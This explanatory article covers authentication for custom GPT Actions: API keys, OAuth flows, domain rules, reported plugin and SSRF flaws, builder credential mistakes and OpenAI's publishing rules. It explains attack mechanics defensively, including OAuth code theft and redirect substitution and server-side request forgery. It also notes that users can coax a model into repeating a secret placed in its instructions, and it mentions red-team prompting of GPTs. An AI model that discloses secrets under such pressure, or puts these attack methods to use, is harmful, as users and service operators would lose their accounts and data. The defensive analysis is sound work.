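With an API key, the restaurant's server can reject the script that reserves every table, because the script doesn't have the key. But the GPT sends the same key whether Tom or a stranger is using it, so the key identifies only the GPT. OpenAI recommended API keys for APIs that did something slightly more consequential than an open API would but didn't need individual users to sign in.

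Suppose the restaurant adds a `listReservations` endpoint, which takes an email address and returns the bookings made under it. Anyone who uses the GPT can type Tom's address and find out when he will be away from home. The key doesn't prevent this, because the request does come from the GPT. The restaurant would have to verify the user's identity as well, for example by emailing Tom a code, or switch to OAuth.

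Users couldn't supply their own API keys. In *How to handle user API keys in custom actions*, a builder wanted each user to type a personal key into the chat and told the GPT to put it in a header, but the header never arrived. Another participant explained that the API key setting could hold only the builder's key. The builder decided to set up OAuth.

The key was also safe only if the builder put it in the authentication settings. One builder, whose GPT searched YouTube, wrote the key into the schema as the only permitted value of a parameter, and said the GPT wasn't going to be public. The person who started the thread about bearer tokens had uploaded the token in a text file and told the GPT to use it, which didn't work. Both methods put the secret in material that the model reads, so a user might get the model to repeat it. For this reason, a participant in *CustomGPT Action API Connection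 working* warned another builder never to put a key in the schema.

### Are custom headers supported or not?

OpenAI's help page offers a custom header for the API key, but its production notes say that custom headers "are not supported". Both statements are true if the second applies only to headers that a builder defines in the schema.

The authentication settings accepted one secret and one header name. The builder in *GPT Actions Custom API Key header returns 400*, for example, entered `X-Cybozu-API-Token`, the name that the business database Kintone expects. The editor normally ignored headers defined in the schema, which would otherwise have been ordinary parameters for the model to fill in. This was a problem for a builder in the thread *GPT action*, whose service needed two headers to authenticate.

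The evidence is mixed. One participant in that thread said a header in the schema had begun to work in an Action that had to send a fixed version date to Notion, the note-taking service. But the Kintone builder found that the server rejected requests from the GPT even though the same request succeeded from other tools. The GPT's log showed the request's domain, method, path and parameters but not its headers, so the builder couldn't see whether ChatGPT had sent the key. Builders could therefore expect Actions to support one custom header for a key, but should have tested even that.

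### OAuth: each user signs in

OAuth lets a person give one service access to an account on another without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard also known as RFC 6749, lists the drawbacks of sharing passwords. The outside service has to store the password and can do anything the user can. The user can cut that service off only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other service that has it. With OAuth, the user signs in with the company that holds the account, and that company issues an access token. The company can limit what the token permits and how long it lasts.

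Suppose that the restaurant has customer accounts and wants the GPT's reservations to appear in them. ChatGPT needs a token for Tom's account. The restaurant runs both the sign-in page and the API, and its builder fills in these fields in the GPT editor:

| Field | The restaurant's value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Client ID | `table-gpt` | Identifies the GPT to the sign-in server |
| Client secret | A long random string | Shows that a request for a token comes from ChatGPT |
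| Authorization URL | `api.example.com/oauth/authorize` | The page where Tom signs in |
| Token URL | `api.example.com/oauth/token` | The address where ChatGPT obtains the token |
| Scope | `bookings` | What the token permits |
| Token exchange method | POST | How ChatGPT asks for the token |

Users could see the client ID, but OpenAI kept the client secret encrypted. A builder who connected a GPT to somebody else's service got both values from that service. OpenAI's *GPT Action Library* shows this for the file-storage company Box.

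The scope determined how much of the account the GPT could access. *OAuth2 Example*, a guide from Guru, which stores companies' internal knowledge, requests permission to read cards and announcements and to write drafts. OpenAI's Box example includes permission to read all of a user's files and folders. An Action that needed only one folder would still have held a token for all of them, unless Box or the user restricted it. The OAuth standard allows a service to grant less than the scope requests, but the service must then tell the client what it granted.

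#### From the sign-in button to the booking

Tom doesn't have to sign in when he opens the GPT. He sends a message that needs the Action, and ChatGPT shows him a button that reads "Sign in to" followed by the service's domain. When he clicks it, his browser goes to the authorization URL with a request like this one, split over several lines for legibility:

```
GET https://api.example.com/oauth/authorize
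    ?response_type=code
    &client_id=table-gpt
    &redirect_uri=https://chatgpt.com/aip/g-tables/oauth/callback
    &scope=bookings
    &state=7f31c2
```

The restaurant shows Tom its own sign-in page, checks his password and asks whether he wants to give ChatGPT access. The password doesn't pass through ChatGPT. If Tom agrees, the restaurant sends his browser back to the callback address, the `redirect_uri` in the request, and adds a short-lived authorization code:

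```
https://chatgpt.com/aip/g-tables/oauth/callback?code=C-4410&state=7f31c2
```

ChatGPT now has a code but no token. It obtains the token by contacting the restaurant's server directly, without involving Tom's browser:

```
POST https://api.example.com/oauth/token

grant_type=authorization_code
client_id=table-gpt
client_secret=(the long random string)
code=C-4410
redirect_uri=https://chatgpt.com/aip/g-tables/oauth/callback
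```

The server checks the client secret, the code and the callback address, and replies:

```json
{"access_token": "T-5521", "token_type": "bearer",
 "refresh_token": "R-9034", "expires_in": 3600}
```

From then on ChatGPT attaches Tom's access token to his requests. The reservation itself has the same body as before, with one extra line above it:

```
POST https://api.example.com/reservations
Authorization: Bearer T-5521

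{"slot_id": "F16-2000-07", "name": "Tom Reed", "email": "tom@example.com"}
```

The restaurant could now remove `name` and `email` from the schema, because the token is linked to an account that already contains them. OAuth can reduce what the model has to collect from the chat if the builder removes such fields.

The access token in this example lasts for an hour (3,600 seconds). When it expires, ChatGPT can send the refresh token to the token URL and receive a new access token, so Tom doesn't have to sign in again. The service doesn't have to issue a refresh token. If it does, the standard says the client sends it only to the server that issues tokens, never to the API. This separation gives less protection when one company runs both, as the restaurant does, but a copied log of API requests still wouldn't contain the refresh token.

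#### Why there is a code as well as a token

The restaurant puts a code in the callback address, rather than the token itself, because that address passes through Tom's browser, where other software on his device might read it. A stolen code is much less useful than a stolen token, because exchanging it also requires the client secret. Hardt adds that a code must work only once and should expire within ten minutes. If somebody presents a code a second time, the server must refuse it and should, if possible, cancel any tokens already issued for it.

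#### What the state value prevents

The `state` value protects against a different attack. An attacker could begin signing in with his own restaurant account, copy the callback link before ChatGPT has used the code, and persuade Tom to open it. If ChatGPT accepted the link, it would connect Tom's GPT to the attacker's account, and any reservations Tom made would appear there. ChatGPT can prevent this by comparing the state in the link with the one it created for Tom's sign-in. They won't match, because the attacker's link contains a value from another session.

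OpenAI required services to use the state value, whereas the standard only recommends that the client send one. The difference is small for the service, because the standard already requires a server to return any state it receives. ChatGPT apparently did send one, since a callback address that a builder copied into the thread *Custom GPT Action* contains both a code and a state value.

#### Why each GPT had its own callback address

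The callback address contained the GPT's ID. A service can send codes only to addresses on a list it keeps. If the restaurant registers the whole address, the standard requires its server to compare that address character by character with the one in the request. So if somebody substituted their own address, the restaurant wouldn't send Tom's code there.

The editor showed the callback address only after the builder had added the Action. Guru therefore has builders enter the OAuth details in ChatGPT, return to the GPT's configuration page for the callback address, and then register it with Guru. OpenAI accepted the same path on two domains, chat.openai.com and chatgpt.com, and recommended registering both. The address had to be the same in the sign-in request and the token exchange. In *OAuth requests to GPTs on Mobile sending mixed redirect uris*, a builder reported that sign-ins failed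 when ChatGPT used one domain for the request and the other for the exchange.

A company with several GPTs had to register each one or use a wildcard, a pattern that matches them all. OpenAI left that choice to the builder's "risk tolerance". With a wildcard, the restaurant would no longer check which GPT's callback received the code. The client secret would still protect the exchange, but a mistake with the secret would matter more.

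### Does the authorization URL return the token?

OpenAI's authentication page says that the `authorization_url` endpoint should return the access token. Under the OAuth standard, however, the token endpoint returns it, which for the restaurant is the token URL. The authorization endpoint only signs the user in and returns a code.

In OAuth's implicit grant, designed for programs that run inside a browser, the authorization endpoint does return a token. OpenAI's page can't be describing that grant, because its sample request has the grant type `authorization_code` and includes a client secret, neither of which belongs to the implicit grant. The sample response also contains a refresh token, which the standard forbids an authorization server to issue in that flow.

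OpenAI's page almost certainly names the wrong URL, because what builders saw agrees with the standard. The callback address in *Custom GPT Action* contained a code where an implicit grant would have put a token. A builder in *GPT Actions Error* also found a code in the callback, along with a state value. Guru's guide gives separate authorization and token URLs, and OpenAI's own editor had a field for each.

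If a builder followed that sentence literally, Tom would click the sign-in button and his browser would load a few lines of JSON, possibly containing a working token, instead of a sign-in form.

### Why the OAuth addresses had to match the API's domain

OpenAI required all domains in an OAuth flow to match the domain of the API's main endpoints, with exceptions for Google, Microsoft and Adobe. The restaurant meets the rule because everything is on example.com. The editor's error message used the term "root domain", which suggests the restaurant could also have put the sign-in page at login.example.com and the API at api.example.com.

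The production notes don't explain the rule, but it is easy to see what could happen without it. A builder could combine the sign-in page of a well-known service with an API on the builder's own server. Users would sign in on the genuine page, and ChatGPT would then attach their tokens to requests that went to the builder. The builder could use those tokens to open the accounts directly. If the domains match, ChatGPT returns the token to the organisation that issued it. (The rule only compared addresses in the settings; proving control of a domain through its DNS records was a separate step before publication.)

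The rule also blocked ordinary uses. The builder who started *GPT Actions Error* wanted to use Yahoo's fantasy sports service, which has its sign-in page on yahoo.com and its API on yahooapis.com. Others had trouble with HubSpot, a sales software provider, and with Google. Google's addresses soon became an exception. A participant posted a working combination for Gmail, with the sign-in page on google.com and the other two addresses on googleapis.com.

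The scope of the exceptions is less clear. OpenAI's wording exempts the three companies' OAuth domains without limiting them to those companies' own APIs. A restaurant could therefore have let customers sign in with Google and sent the resulting token to its own server. Many honest websites use this design, but it would have weakened the protection that the rule gave everyone else, because the token would leave the company that issued it. However, in *GPT Actions OAuth 2.0 Root Domain Exception*, an organisation that combined Microsoft's sign-in with an API on its own domain got the error and asked OpenAI for an exemption. The request may have come before the exception for Microsoft, or the editor may have applied the exception more narrowly than the notes suggest.

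### When a builder puts a relay in between

Some builders got around the rule by giving every address the same short-link domain. Others in the thread found that this didn't work, and one warned against trusting link shorteners with sign-in information. A more reliable method was to use a relay, a small server that the builder controlled. ChatGPT sent the sign-in, token and API requests to the relay, which passed them on to the real service. One builder explained how to set this up with a server and web address from Google's cloud platform. Builders also used relays to add whatever extra headers a service required.

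With a relay, the builder's server can read requests and replies that would otherwise pass directly between OpenAI and a service such as Yahoo. If the OAuth exchange also runs through the relay, the server can copy the user's access token. Some of Ma and colleagues' participants feared losing their passwords. That fear would be misplaced if the user types the password only on Yahoo's page, but the builder could still use the token to read the account.

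The domain rule probably existed to keep tokens out of builders' hands, but in these cases it gave builders a reason to handle tokens themselves. The sign-in button showed the relay's domain, which would have warned an attentive user. But someone who expected Yahoo might have taken an unfamiliar address ending in "app.run" for a technical detail.

The builders in these threads seemed to want users' tokens only to make their Actions work. But a relay is another server that somebody has to secure, and several builders were clearly learning about OAuth as they went.

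### Open and protected endpoints in one Action

An Action could combine one authentication type with endpoints that needed none. It couldn't use an API key for some endpoints and OAuth for others; for that, the builder had to create two Actions. The restaurant could let anybody search for a table and ask for a sign-in only when somebody wanted to book. OpenAI's sample schema for a to-do list leaves its reading endpoint open with an empty `security` setting, and the restaurant could do the same:

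```yaml
  /tables:
    get:
      operationId: findTables
      security: []
```

This spares Tom a sign-in he doesn't need yet. It also seems to help his privacy, because a search doesn't have to be tied to an account. It is unclear how much privacy this gives him once he has signed in. OpenAI's authentication page says the user's token accompanied each request to the Action and mentions no exception for open endpoints. Even without the token, the conversation ID could link the search to a later booking.

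### What each option protects, and from whom

| | None | API key | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the server can identify | Nobody, beyond temporary IDs | The GPT, or anyone else who has its key | The account of each user |
| Who holds the secret | There is none | The builder, the API operator and OpenAI | OpenAI and the API operator hold the tokens; the builder also has the client secret |
| What a leak exposes | No credential, but anyone can already call the endpoint | Everything the key permits, until the operator replaces it | For an access token, one account within its scope until it expires |
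| What the operator can link to a named person | Parameters that contain a name or email address, and requests it can connect to them through temporary IDs | The same as with None | Every request that carries the token, if the account has the person's name |

Leaking an API key is usually worse than leaking an OAuth client secret, because the key alone may give a thief access to every user's data. A leaked client secret is still serious, but the thief also needs a user's authorization code or refresh token to get into an account. OAuth is also the only option that protects users from one another without a further check by the service. With OAuth, `listReservations` can ignore any email address typed into the chat and return only the signed-in user's bookings, so a stranger can no longer look up Tom's.

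These protections limit who may call the API. They don't restrict what the API operator, who receives the user's data, does with a request after accepting it. If the restaurant's schema has an `original_text` parameter, the restaurant gets Tom's remark about his wife's chemotherapy under any of the three settings. An API key would also help assure the restaurant that the remark came from a real user of its GPT.

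OAuth makes such a remark easier to tie to a person. Suppose `findTables` has the free-text `notes` field, and Tom searches for a table but doesn't book. With None or an API key, the restaurant learns that somebody in a party of four has just finished chemotherapy. It could attach a name only if Tom booked in the same conversation or if it managed to link the temporary IDs. With OAuth on that endpoint, the remark arrives with a token for Tom's account, which may contain his phone number and a list of his past visits. A search next month will lead to the same account, long after the temporary user ID has expired.

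Tom might not notice the difference when he approves a call. In 2023, a builder testing a Gmail assistant was puzzled to see only `{}`, an empty set of parameters, in the approval dialogue. The schema had defined no parameters for listing messages. If the sign-in had worked, the request would still have carried a token for the user's Gmail account. This is one report from the month Actions launched, and OpenAI may have changed the dialogue since, but it suggests that a user could approve a request that seemed empty and still identify themselves to the operator.

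Users could later disconnect an account. A participant in *[oAuth and GPT action]* explains that the GPT's privacy settings had a log-out button under "Connected Accounts". According to OpenAI's help page, users could also review and manage these connections. After logging out, a user would have to sign in again before ChatGPT could use the account. The restaurant would keep its copy of everything Tom had already sent, and he would have to ask the restaurant to delete it.

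## What security flaws have been found in sign-in and requests?

Researchers found three flaws in how users signed in to ChatGPT plugins, the predecessors of Actions, and one in how Actions sent requests. OpenAI was responsible for the request flaw and one of the sign-in flaws. The other two sign-in flaws were in software run by plugin makers and a supplier. Some GPT builders also put keys and passwords at risk through simpler mistakes.

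### Three flaws in plugin sign-in

Salt Labs, the research division of Salt Security, which sells API security products, disclosed all of the plugin flaws. Carmel (2024) described them in *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* on 13 March 2024, after the companies responsible had fixed them. Six days later, OpenAI stopped users from starting new chats with plugins.

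#### ChatGPT installed plugins that users hadn't chosen

The first flaw was in ChatGPT itself. When a user installed a plugin that required OAuth, the plugin's website sent the user's browser back to ChatGPT with a code, and ChatGPT then installed the plugin. ChatGPT used a state value that was meant to show that the same user had started the installation, but the value wasn't random, so an attacker could guess it. A user who opened an attacker's link could end up with the attacker's plugin installed without confirming anything. The link led to OpenAI's own domain, so checking the address carefully wouldn't have helped.

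In the restaurant example, an attack of this kind would have put Tom's bookings in somebody else's account. Here the attacker also controlled the plugin, and Carmel points out that the plugin could have made ChatGPT forward almost everything the user wrote, including passwords. However, users normally switched plugins on for a particular chat, and he doesn't say whether a plugin they hadn't chosen to install would have been active immediately.

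This was OpenAI's error, and a random state value tied to the user's session would have prevented it. Salt Labs found the flaw on 25 June 2023 and reported it to OpenAI on 10 July. Yaniv Balmas, the head researcher at Salt Labs, said OpenAI had fixed it, according to TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*. The published timeline doesn't date OpenAI's fix, but it shows that all the companies had finished theirs by 27 February 2024.

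#### A supplier issued codes for other people's accounts

PluginLab made a framework that other companies used to build plugins, and its sign-in server issued authorization codes without checking who was requesting them. The server identified each account by a value that anyone could work out from the owner's email address. An attacker who knew the address could get a code for that person's account without the victim clicking on anything.

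Carmel demonstrated the problem with AskTheCode, a plugin that answered questions about code stored on GitHub. Users had given the plugin access to their GitHub repositories, and its service stored the credentials, so anyone who took over a user's AskTheCode account could also read that user's private code.

PluginLab was at fault, and the makers of the dozens of affected plugins inherited the flaw by using its framework. PluginLab's server should have verified each user's identity before issuing a code, and no setting in ChatGPT could have made up for the missing check. The attacker could work from their own ChatGPT account or contact the plugin directly, so the victim would have had no request to refuse. Salt Labs reported the flaw to PluginLab in September 2023. Carmel writes that PluginLab acted very quickly, and the company said its own investigation had found no compromised user data.

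#### Sign-in pages sent codes to the wrong place

The third flaw affected several plugins. Carmel names one, a chart-making plugin from Kesem AI. Its sign-in page sent a user's code to whatever callback address the request contained. An attacker could put their own address in a link and receive the code when a victim opened it.

A stolen code is normally of limited use without the client secret, but ChatGPT held the secret and could complete the exchange when the attacker submitted the code from their own ChatGPT account. This would connect the attacker's ChatGPT account to the victim's plugin account.

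The API operators made this mistake, which they would have prevented by comparing callback addresses exactly, as the OAuth standard specifies. Checking the address again at the token exchange would also have exposed the substitution. Kesem AI fixed its sign-in page after Salt Labs reported the problem in September 2023.

Some plugins checked only the domain of the callback address, which wasn't enough because every plugin's callback was on the same OpenAI domain. An attacker could substitute the callback of a plugin they had made, and ChatGPT would pass the code on to the attacker's server.

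Salt Security (2024) said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the three flaws. This is only partly reassuring, because an outside research team wouldn't normally see the server logs of dozens of plugins. Balmas called exploitation "very theoretical" but expected attackers to manage it eventually.

### Did Actions solve these problems?

Carmel considers GPTs a major improvement over plugins and says they deal with most of the problems he describes. He seems to be right about the flaw in ChatGPT, because a GPT came with its Actions already attached, so there was no separate plugin for an attacker to install, and OpenAI's documentation required a state value.

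He also credits OpenAI with warning users every time ChatGPT sent data to a third party, but a user who had chosen "always allow" could send data without seeing another prompt. The prompt also wouldn't have stopped someone from taking over an account through a faulty sign-in server.

OpenAI couldn't remove the other two flaws by redesigning ChatGPT, because they were in servers it didn't run. The operator of an API connected to a GPT could repeat either mistake, so Carmel asked OpenAI to add a sentence to its plugin and Actions documentation stressing that developers must check the callback address strictly.

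OpenAI's authentication page for Actions has no such warning. It discusses callback addresses under a heading about failed sign-ins, as something to register so that the login works, and doesn't explain the risk of registering a wildcard. A wildcard that matches every GPT's callback has the same weakness as checking only the domain, because the sign-in server will accept the callback of an attacker's GPT. The later comparison at the token exchange may still catch the substitution, but the builder has given up the first of two checks.

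Salt Labs also reported a flaw in GPTs but gave few details. Carmel wrote that it affected "several third-party GPTs" and promised to describe it in another article. Balmas told TechTarget that GPTs were "better secured than plugins, but definitely not hermetic" and that the impact was very similar to that of the plugin flaws. He declined to say more until OpenAI had time to fix the issue.

It is unclear from these statements who was at fault. A flaw in several third-party GPTs suggests a mistake by builders or API operators, but one that OpenAI had to fix suggests a mistake in ChatGPT. In its press release, Salt Security went further than either researcher, saying that GPTs "pose similar security risks as plugins". Without a technical description, this claim is weak evidence against Actions, especially since it comes from a company that sells security products.

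### How a builder could reach OpenAI's internal network

A flaw disclosed in 2025 was definitely in Actions. Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found it while working on a custom GPT, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*. The builder of an Action chose the web address, and OpenAI's servers sent the request. OpenAI didn't check these addresses properly, so a builder could make its servers send requests to internal systems that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

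Krut used the flaw to query the Instance Metadata Service of Azure, the Microsoft cloud platform on which OpenAI ran part of its infrastructure. This service provides a program running on Azure with its machine's configuration, and can issue it an access token for other parts of the cloud. With ChatGPT's token, Krut could have accessed the infrastructure behind ChatGPT. SecurityWeek doesn't report what the token permitted, so it is hard to judge what an attacker could have accessed, or whether that included users' conversations.

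OpenAI was at fault. It should have checked where each request would end up and refused to contact internal addresses. Its TLS and certificate requirements evidently didn't keep requests away from the metadata service. A different authentication option wouldn't have protected OpenAI either, because all three options concern whether an API should accept a request from ChatGPT. In this case the attacker was the builder, who controlled the settings.

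The danger was well known before Actions existed. Christopher Jess of Black Duck, an application security company, notes in the same article that request forgery had been in the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web application security risks, since 2021. Actions launched in 2023 and let any paying user choose addresses for OpenAI's servers to contact, a feature in which a developer would look for this problem.

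Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security problems. He said the company rated it high severity and patched it quickly.

ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) describes an unrelated request forgery flaw, CVE-2024-27564, that is easy to confuse with this one. Attackers tried to exploit it 10,479 times in a week. It was in a separate open-source program, not in OpenAI's ChatGPT, so the attacks are not evidence about the safety of Actions.

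### Mistakes builders made with credentials

A builder could also expose an API or its users even if ChatGPT and the sign-in server had no flaws. Several of the builders on OpenAI's forum did this, or nearly did, while trying to get an Action to work.

#### Leaving an endpoint open when it changes data

Suppose the restaurant adds an endpoint for cancelling reservations and leaves authentication set to None, the default. Anyone who learns the endpoint's address and has a valid reference number can cancel Tom's reservation. ChatGPT's approval prompt won't prevent this, because they can send the request straight to the restaurant's server.

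The API operator is responsible for this mistake, since only the server can reject the request. OAuth would be the right safeguard, because an API key wouldn't stop a stranger from cancelling the table reservation through the GPT.

#### Putting a secret where the model can read it

Putting a key in the GPT's instructions exposes it as much as putting it in a schema or an uploaded file, as builders on the forum did.

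A builder might instruct the model never to reveal the key. This makes the model less likely to repeat it, but it doesn't control access the way a password check does, and users can keep rephrasing their requests until one works. If the builder pays for each API call, anyone who gets the key can also run up the bill.

The builder is at fault here, since storing the key in the authentication settings would have protected it. Moving it there after a leak isn't enough, because anyone who has already copied the key can keep using it. The builder also needs the API operator to cancel the old key and issue a new one.

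#### Asking users to type credentials into the chat

Some Actions had parameters for passwords. If the restaurant's GPT asks for Tom's account password and sends it to a login endpoint, the password is in both the conversation OpenAI stores and the request the restaurant receives. If the endpoint uses GET, the password is probably in the server's access log too. If the GPT has a second Action with a conversation parameter, the model may also send the password to that Action's service.

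OAuth avoids all of this because Tom types his password on the restaurant's own page. The builder is responsible for choosing the riskier method, although Tom may not object to giving his password when the GPT has already prompted him for his name and email address.

Some services give each customer a personal API key and don't offer OAuth, and an Action's settings couldn't hold users' own keys. To connect to such a service, a builder could either ask users to paste their keys into the chat or run a server that offered its own OAuth sign-in and stored each user's key. The server would keep the keys out of ChatGPT, but a mistake in its sign-in system could expose every connected account, as with AskTheCode and its users' GitHub credentials.

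## What must a builder verify and disclose before publishing?

A builder who kept a GPT private didn't have to verify anything or publish a privacy policy. To share a GPT through a public link, the builder had to supply a privacy policy URL for every Action. To list it in the GPT Store, the builder also needed a profile that showed a name or a website.

### Requirements at each sharing level

OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists five sharing levels. The table combines the two levels that make a GPT available to a whole workspace (an account that an organisation manages for its members).

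| Sharing level | Who could use the GPT | Builder profile | Privacy policy URL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite-only | The builder and, in a workspace, up to 100 chosen people or groups | No | Optional |
| Workspace | Any member, or any member with the link | No | Optional |
| Anyone with the link | Anyone who had the link | Not among the listed requirements | One for each Action |
| GPT Store | The public | Yes | One for each Action |

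These requirements depended on who could use a GPT, regardless of what data its Actions collected. A company could give thousands of employees a GPT that sent their salary details to an outside server, and OpenAI would not require a privacy policy.

A builder could let colleagues in a workspace view a GPT's settings, but OpenAI didn't offer that permission for GPTs shared by public link or in the Store. Someone who found the restaurant's GPT in the Store could see its name, description and builder profile, but not the settings that determined what it would send.

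OpenAI closed most of these routes to new GPTs during 2026. According to its *Creating and editing GPTs*, people with personal accounts could no longer create or publish new GPTs by mid-August, and most Enterprise workspaces could no longer create them from 26 October.

### The builder profile

The profile requirement dates from the opening of the Store. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI GPT Store Launch Opens Next Week* (2024) reproduces an email in which OpenAI told builders to enable "your name or a verified website". The restaurant's owner would add billing details to her account to appear under a name, or would have to prove that she controlled example.com to show that domain instead. A profile could also include links to verified social media accounts.

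In the forum thread *How to verify OpenAi profile and active builder profile*, a builder without a domain and another who had just paid for ChatGPT Plus couldn't find where to add billing details for verification. Some participants concluded that only a domain would work, though one of them said that several coworkers had verified with billing information and published GPTs for everyone. OpenAI's help pages don't explain how it checked a builder's name against the billing details.

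### How a DNS record verifies a domain

The domain name system (DNS) is the public directory computers use to find the server behind a web address. A domain's DNS settings can also hold TXT records, short pieces of text that anyone can look up. Only a person with access to those settings can add a TXT record.

The owner entered example.com in her builder profile, and ChatGPT gave her a unique string. She then added it to the domain's settings as a record like this:

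```
example.com   TXT   "openai-domain-verification=dv-7Kq2mX"
```

OpenAI looked up the TXT record and, if it found the string, marked the domain as verified. A builder in *Where do I get the TXT record from OpenAI to verify Domain Ownership* didn't know whether to paste the whole string or only the part after the equals sign. Another builder struggled with verification for more than two days before removing "www" from the address. OpenAI warned that a new record could take up to 24 hours to spread through the DNS.

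Only one OpenAI organisation could verify a given domain. If an IT department had already verified the company's domain so that staff could sign in with their work accounts, a colleague who built GPTs in a separate OpenAI organisation couldn't verify it again for a builder profile.

### Did builders need a verified domain?

For a time, OpenAI's help pages were inconsistent about whether a builder had to verify a domain before publishing to the GPT Store. *Domain Verification* described this as a requirement in June 2026. But the launch rules of January 2024 had allowed a name instead, and the page on sharing still listed billing details as an alternative in November 2026.

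By late August 2026, OpenAI had renamed and rewritten the conflicting page. It now says only that domain verification "can also support" a builder profile that uses a verified website. The older wording, which treated the website route as the only one, was therefore probably a mistake. People with personal accounts could use either route for as long as they could publish GPTs. A company's staff may have had less choice, because a workspace administrator sometimes had to set up or approve the profile.

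### Did the domain have to match the Action?

The verified domain almost certainly didn't have to match the domain that the Action called. OpenAI describes the verified domain as the source of the website link in the builder profile and doesn't connect it with the schema. A builder who verified through billing details had no verified domain to match.

OpenAI also expected builders to call other people's servers. For instance, the weather example in *Getting started with GPT Actions* calls api.weather.gov, a domain builders couldn't have verified as their own. The only domain-matching rule in OpenAI's production notes required OAuth sign-in addresses to share the API's domain.

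The restaurant's owner could therefore display example.com on her profile while the GPT sent every booking to a server at an unrelated address.

### What a verified domain proves

A TXT record proves that somebody could change a domain's DNS settings when OpenAI checked. This gave some protection against impersonation, because a stranger couldn't publish a GPT with a restaurant's domain on the profile, but the stranger could still buy a similar domain and verify that. One forum participant advised builders without a website to buy a domain and put up a page, "even if that page is blank".

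The TXT record used to verify a domain doesn't encrypt anything or show what happens to users' data. TLS provides the encryption, although OpenAI claimed on a page from June 2026 that domain verification "ensures secure communications".

### When was a privacy policy URL "valid"?

Each Action in a public GPT needed its own "valid" privacy policy URL, but OpenAI's help pages don't define "valid". In the thread *Custom GPT*, a builder whose policy pages didn't work asked what the term meant and whether a template existed. Another participant had searched online and found nothing.

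The most common obstacle to publishing may have been an empty privacy policy URL field. *GPT with a privacy policy Action configured* is a builder's account of spending hours on an error message about valid URLs. The message contained a link that opened a new Action, so he thought he had to define the policy there. The error went away when he entered the URL in a field at the bottom of his existing Action.

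*"Privacy Policy" URLs for GPT Actions* includes a privacy policy template that one participant posted and another filled in, hosted on a personal domain and used to publish a GPT. The template states that the company "does not hold any data persistently" and deletes everything immediately after the interaction. A restaurant that copied this wording would break the promise by keeping reservations after confirming them. The participant who posted the template warned others to make sure that it matched their actual practices.

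OpenAI thus seems to have checked that the field contained an acceptable web address. It may have rejected some addresses, since two builders couldn't get policies hosted on app platforms to work, but neither reported why. These are only a handful of accounts, and OpenAI could have changed the check later. Neither the threads nor OpenAI's help pages mention anyone comparing a policy with the Action's schema.

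The rule was also awkward for builders who used other people's APIs. The builder who started the thread wanted to call public APIs that had no privacy policy, and said he couldn't know what their operators did with users' input. Someone suggested a policy stating that he collected nothing and that OpenAI's privacy policy covered all interactions. Such a statement would have been misleading, because the API operators would still receive users' input and OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't bind them.

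### What the review and appeal covered

When OpenAI announced GPTs in 2023, it said it had set up systems to review them against its usage policies and keep out harmful ones, such as those involving fraud, hateful content or adult themes. In January 2024 it said the GPT Store used both human and automated review. By November 2026 its page on sharing GPTs mentioned only automatic checks, although OpenAI may still have used human reviewers.

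ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes an October 2026 document in which OpenAI says that a GPT that stays private to a person or workspace is moderated only when a customer initiates it, for instance after a user reports the GPT.

Some researchers doubt that the review worked well even for the content it was meant to catch. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) presents an automated test that collects GPTs from the Store, writes prompts designed to make each one break a particular policy, and uses a language model to judge the replies. The results suggest that rule-breaking GPTs were common despite the review. The test examined what GPTs wrote to users, so it provides little evidence about what their Actions sent elsewhere.

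A builder could appeal if OpenAI blocked a GPT for violating its usage policies or brand guidelines. During the appeal the builder could usually keep using the GPT privately, but couldn't edit or share it. An appeal didn't help someone whose account was ineligible to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* had a heading for denied appeals, but the text below it repeated the paragraph about approved ones.

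### Which data did OpenAI prohibit?

OpenAI introduced rules specifically for GPT builders on 10 January 2024. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) records that builders could not ask users for "sensitive identifiers" or misrepresent a GPT's purpose. These identifiers included payment card details, government ID numbers, API keys and passwords. The restaurant's GPT would have broken this rule if it had asked Tom for his account password.

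On 29 October 2025 OpenAI adopted one set of policies for all its products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect from 20 November 2026, contain no rule about passwords in GPTs, but they prohibit fraud and "attempts to compromise the privacy of others". Those rules would cover a GPT that stole passwords, but it is less clear that they would cover one that asked for a password to sign a user in.

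Actions also fell under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which prohibit outright payment card data and "Protected Health Information" as defined by HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. HIPAA mainly concerns organisations such as hospitals and health insurers, so a restaurant that received Tom's remark about chemotherapy probably wouldn't break this rule. A broader clause covers other data that privacy laws treat as sensitive. A builder could process such data only as the user would reasonably expect, and needed explicit consent where the law required it. The terms don't mention passwords, though this clause may cover them.

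The terms also bar builders from collecting any personal data "beyond what is reasonably necessary for the disclosed purposes". Builders may use and store requests only to respond to them, to follow the instructions in them or to comply with the law. If the restaurant kept Tom's whole message in an `original_text` field to improve its service, it would struggle to justify this as necessary for booking a table.

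Builders must also show users a legally adequate privacy notice before processing their data. *OpenAI specifies further plugin exports rules* (Bai, 2024) dates that duty to January 2024. OpenAI's written requirements were fairly strict, but its documented check before publication was much weaker, since it required a URL and left the builder to comply with the rest.

### Who was responsible once the data had left?

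Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), builders are "solely responsible" for the Actions in their GPTs. OpenAI is "not responsible for App Data after it has been provided" to an outside service. App Data means the parts of a user's content that ChatGPT sends, along with information such as the user's country and state. (Developers who inspected Action requests found no region in them, so the reference to location may apply only to apps.)

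Under the developer terms, the builder is responsible for the security of the API and of any requests the builder receives, and must tell OpenAI promptly about a breach. The builder also agrees to compensate OpenAI if a third party makes a claim against OpenAI over the Action.

This arrangement suits a restaurant that runs its own server, but it works less well when the builder and the API operator are unconnected. The developer terms cover Actions that connect to "another service that exposes an API", so a builder who uses the National Weather Service's API has to promise that it complies with OpenAI's terms. But the Weather Service doesn't accept those terms merely by running a public API. The organisation that receives the data might therefore have no agreement with OpenAI about how to handle it.

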